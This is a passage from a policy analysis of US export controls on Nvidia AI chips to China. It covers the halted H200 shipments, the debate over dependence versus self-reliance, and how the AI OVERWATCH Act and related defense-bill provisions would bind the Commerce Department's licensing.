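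Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 without explaining it or saying whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on October 25. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, but IFP puts the price of the much weaker H20 at $11,500. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or the stockpile is smaller than the two people said.

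If the stockpile is real, the sales have so far used up high-bandwidth memory without doing China much good. Each H200 has six stacks of this memory, which Blackwell chips also need, so 600,000 H200s use 3.6 million stacks.

### Dependence and self-reliance

The administration defends the sales on economic and strategic grounds. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and Kessler said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In July 2025, Lutnick said of the H20 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that sales keep China dependent on American suppliers and that the revenue pays for American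 research, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market.

Allen answered both arguments in his Senate testimony on December 2, 2025, six days before Trump's announcement. He was discussing export controls in general and did not mention the H20 or H200. He argued that they wrongly assume China's strategy depends mainly on what the United States does. Open trade did not keep China dependent in solar cells or electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates production of both. Tesla expanded into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, which now also serve its competitors.

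Allen does not claim that controls would have stopped China's rise in solar power or electric vehicles, and he thinks a technology's complexity matters more to how fast China catches up. The two cases show that selling freely can fail to prevent self-reliance, but they do not show that controls slow it down. Chips may also fit the administration's argument better, because they are harder to copy than solar cells and developers build their software around Nvidia's chips.

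Allen also concedes that the controls strengthened China's wish for self-reliance, which he traces to April 2018, when the United States imposed controls on the telecommunications company ZTE. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to the company yet. Allen replies that wanting to replace American technology is not the same as being able to. But YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, and banning a chip in April and licensing it again in July gives other Chinese companies reason for the same fear.

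On revenue, Allen compares AI chips to nuclear submarines. China would gladly buy American submarines, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, and the extra income for American firms would not make up for that. The comparison holds only if AI chips are a similarly strategic technology, which many supporters of the sales would dispute. A simpler reply to ITIF is that Nvidia has been short of factory capacity. While that lasts, Nvidia could make a Blackwell chip for another customer instead of an H200 for a Chinese one, so a ban would cost it little. The revenue argument would be much stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

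Events in 2026 mostly support Allen. Washington offered China better chips than China could make, and Beijing rejected most of them. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials wanted companies to prioritize domestic processors for running models and would allow limited H200 purchases for training. IFP was partly wrong about this, since it had expected Beijing to help pay for H200s. But Chinese companies still want American chips. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October, to more than 6 million yuan, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that meets the US limits. These companies depend on American technology, but their government is trying to end that dependence and can choose which chips to let in meanwhile.

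### A rule the administration can change

Few H200s have reached China, mainly because of decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia rather than the January rule. CNAS calculated that the American lead would still widen if US computing power kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed. But the rule does not keep exports fixed because, as Egan and Sanders stress, it only states current policy. They worry that chipmakers will use the H200 as a precedent to ask for Blackwell sales. BIS could raise the cap to cover the 2.5 million chips that companies have requested but it has not approved, or it could restore the presumption of denial.

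## What a statute would fix in place

BIS issued its H200 rule 36 days after Trump announced the sales, and it could reverse the rule just as quickly. Supporters of codification think controls this important should be harder to undo.

### The durability argument

One argument for a statute is that chip companies, their customers and allied governments plan years ahead, so they will not rely on a control that BIS can reverse within weeks. Another is that if the president can lift a control alone, foreign governments will bargain for him to do so. Researchers at CNAS, IFP, CSIS and RAND supply parts of this reasoning, but none of the four organizations sets out all of it as a case for legislation.

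Egan and Sanders warned that BIS can change the January cap at any stage. This supports the point about quick reversals, though they did not conclude that Congress should act.

None of the four institutions bases its case for a statute on the need to plan years ahead. CSIS comes closest when it notes how long chip redesigns take, but it was objecting to a deadline in the Chip Security Act. The need to plan ahead may matter most for allies. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would press allied governments to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment bound for China. It would give them 150 days to align their controls, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. If Washington wants the Dutch government to give up some of that revenue,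 the Dutch could reasonably ask whether Washington will still be restricting its own companies in two years.

Another argument against a statute is that a lasting ban would give Chinese companies more reason to invest in substitutes. Allen's example of the memory maker YMTC suggests that they respond even to controls they only expect. Supporters can reply that Beijing is already pushing self-reliance as hard as it can, but that is difficult to verify.

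Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, makes the point about bargaining most directly. He writes that the H20 and H200 reversals broke with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable, and that both governments now use chip approvals as leverage. He quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks Beijing's refusal to let in American chips is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on the issue when he met Xi Jinping in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

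But Egan and Heim, arguing for renting chips to Chinese customers, counted bargaining power as an advantage. The two sides disagree about whether an administration would get something worth having in return for access, and estimates of China's computing power cannot settle that.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress came close to legislating in 2025. In September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The requirement would have worked much like a ban while demand exceeded supply, but its effect would have faded if supply caught up.

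The Senate passed the measure, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, says the January rule incorporated the bill's core principles. This presumably refers to the requirement that exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. CNAS doubted that exporters could honestly certify this, but BIS approved large sales anyway. A statute that repeated the requirement and left BIS to judge compliance might not have changed much.

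### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would bind BIS

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the H200 sales. He wanted Congress to oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). His committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 on January 21, with one member voting present.

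That version sets different rules for chips depending on how powerful they are. For chips like the H200, BIS would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a license for China, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the sale in that time by enacting a joint resolution, which has the force of law. For stronger chips, such as the best Blackwells, BIS would have to deny every application, and the president could not waive the ban.

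The bill would also cancel existing licenses for H200-class chips. BIS would then have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The performance thresholds could not change for at least 24 months after that. Later changes would need interagency approval, consultation with Congress and a finding that they would not harm national security.

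The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered to the House defense bill in June, would start the ban at a total processing performance of 21,000, the same ceiling that BIS set in its January rule. The H200 falls below that ceiling, so BIS could still license it after notice. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance per unit of area. BIS would therefore have to refuse a license for a new Nvidia chip exactly as fast as the H200.

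This rule for new chips is meant to stop companies from designing products that fall just under a limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. But it is based only on processing performance and density. A new chip with slow processing and very fast memory would require notice to Congress but would not be banned, even though memory speed usually limits inference. The amendment also excludes chips that companies do not design or market for data centers, whatever their performance. BIS could still restrict both kinds of chips by rule.

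### The Senate and defense-bill versions

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced in April, uses the same thresholds and ban but has no joint-resolution clause. BIS would send Congress the proposed license and a set of certifications, then wait 30 days. The omission matters less than it seems because Congress can always pass a law to stop a sale, and a joint resolution has to clear the same hurdles as any other law. The real additions in both versions are the notice, the delay and the certifications.

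BIS would have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not helped and will not help China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in total computing power. Read strictly, the second condition rules out almost any large sale, and CNAS's criticism of the January safeguards suggests that BIS could rarely meet the first. But the bill sets no penalty for a weak certification and names no one outside the executive branch to check it, so an administration determined to sell could sign the certifications and wait out the 30 days.

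In July Banks announced that the Senate's defense bill would include a revised version of the act. The main change is that the ban would last 18 months. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, describes this as a cut from two years. However, the April bill set no end date for the ban, and its two-year limit applied to changes in the thresholds.

| Version | H200-class chips | Stronger chips |
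|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | 30 days' notice, and Congress can block the sale by joint resolution | Ban with no end date |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Certifications and a 30-day wait | Ban with no end date |
| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Certifications before approval | Ban for 18 months |
| Negotiated defense bill, as reported in December 2026 | 30 days for Congress to block a license | Ban for at least 18 months |

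The change affects who could reconsider the ban. If Congress enacted the defense bill in late December 2026 and the 18 months began then, the ban would expire around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. Under the earlier versions, BIS could not have relaxed the thresholds before late December 2028, even if the administration had submitted its strategy on the first day. Khawam thought that timing "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance".

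BIS's own restrictions would remain after the ban expired until BIS changed them, so expiry alone would not open the Chinese market. But 18 months is shorter than the two to three years a chip redesign takes. The negotiated ban would prevent a sudden reversal in the near term but be much less useful to companies or allies making long-term plans, unless they expected Congress to renew it.

### Notice to Congress and the arms-sales precedent

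Congress has reviewed major arms sales in this way since 1976. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which has stopped a sale. A president who wants a sale will normally veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

Mast's amendment makes this even harder because Congress would have to enact the resolution within 30 days. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, so both chambers would have to pass the resolution in under three weeks to leave any time for an override. The amendment also doesn't give the resolution a fast track to a vote.

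Congress gets most of its influence over arms sales from an informal process. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. If a committee leader objects, the department generally delays the sale while they negotiate. These objections have no legal force, though, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection.

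Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, since the bill is meant to constrain an administration that disagrees with its purpose. Notice would still make sales public before they happened. The public saw the H200 licensing records only in November, months after BIS had approved the licenses. With 30 days' warning, members of Congress could have objected while BIS could still reverse its decision. That would make a sale more politically damaging, but the president could still offer H200s in negotiations if he was willing to accept the damage.

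### A ban and the satellite precedent

A statutory ban applies without any further vote, and repealing it takes an act of Congress. McGuire argues for a broader ban than the bill's. He thinks no policy can allow AI chip sales to China and still be enforceable and protect national security, so the United States should prohibit all such sales.

Khawam would rather extend notice and review to the strongest chips too, without an emergency waiver. He worries that a ban can stay in place through inertia after the reasons for it are gone, while a review process can adapt. The arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it prescribes a procedure without dictating the outcome.

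Congress has fixed a technology control in law before. In 1998, in response to fears about technology transfer to China, it used the defense bill for fiscal 1999 to classify commercial satellites as defense articles and move control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. The stricter rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China. European manufacturers began to market satellites free of American parts, and American manufacturers blamed the law for their falling share of the world market. Demand for commercial satellites also slumped in the early 2000s, so the law was probably not the only cause.

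Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the looser system until the defense bill for fiscal 2013, more than 14 years later. Even then it kept the ban on exports to China. The episode supports Khawam's worry about inertia, but Congress came to regret only the law's effect on sales to friendly countries. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban covers only China and other countries of concern, so it more closely resembles the part of the satellite law that Congress kept. The House and Senate bills would also make exports to most other countries easier by exempting approved American cloud companies from some licenses.

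### Objections to the act

David Sacks, as White House AI czar, objected that the act would take power from the president. He reposted a social media post that called it an assault on presidential authority, adding only the word "Correct." The objection is weak on constitutional grounds because the president's authority over chip exports comes from Congress. Courts have never struck down the arms-sales review process, and Congress has restricted exports directly in several laws, including the satellite law. Sacks's objection has more force as a practical matter, since a president negotiating with Beijing would have less to offer.

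Critics also worry that Congress will be slow to update the law. The thresholds would be locked for 24 months while chips improved, although BIS could still impose stricter controls by rule. The greater risk is that the ban would become pointless if Chinese companies could make equally good chips in large numbers. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores about 12,000 by IFP's figures, so Huawei would need a chip roughly 1.75 times as fast to reach the 21,000 threshold. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group, cites McGuire's forecast that the gap between the best American and Huawei chips will widen from about fivefold to seventeenfold by 2027. If he is right, an 18-month ban is unlikely to become pointless before it expires.

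The ban would also cost chipmakers sales. Khawam says it would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear. The immediate loss would be much smaller. The administration already keeps the best Blackwells out of China, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Faisal. The loss would grow if Nvidia's shortage of factory capacity ended and Congress kept renewing the ban.

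The negotiated bill would be strictest on the chips that the administration already refuses to sell to China. Trump has so far refused to sell Blackwells there, and the bill would prohibit those sales for 18 months. He reversed the policy on H200s, and the bill would subject those sales only to notice, certifications and a congressional resolution that he could veto. It would therefore do much less to prevent another decision like the one on H200s than to prevent Blackwell sales.

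### Where the defense bill stands

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Senate Democrats voted that month against opening debate because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. After the Nvidia scandal broke in November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

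According to Faisal, Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed. He gave it on December 3, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. They had also added language to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Depending on its wording, this addition could limit the renting that Egan and Heim proposed.

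As of December 5, both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and the White House has not publicly endorsed the three measures. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators can still remove the chip measures, as they did with the GAIN AI Act a year ago.
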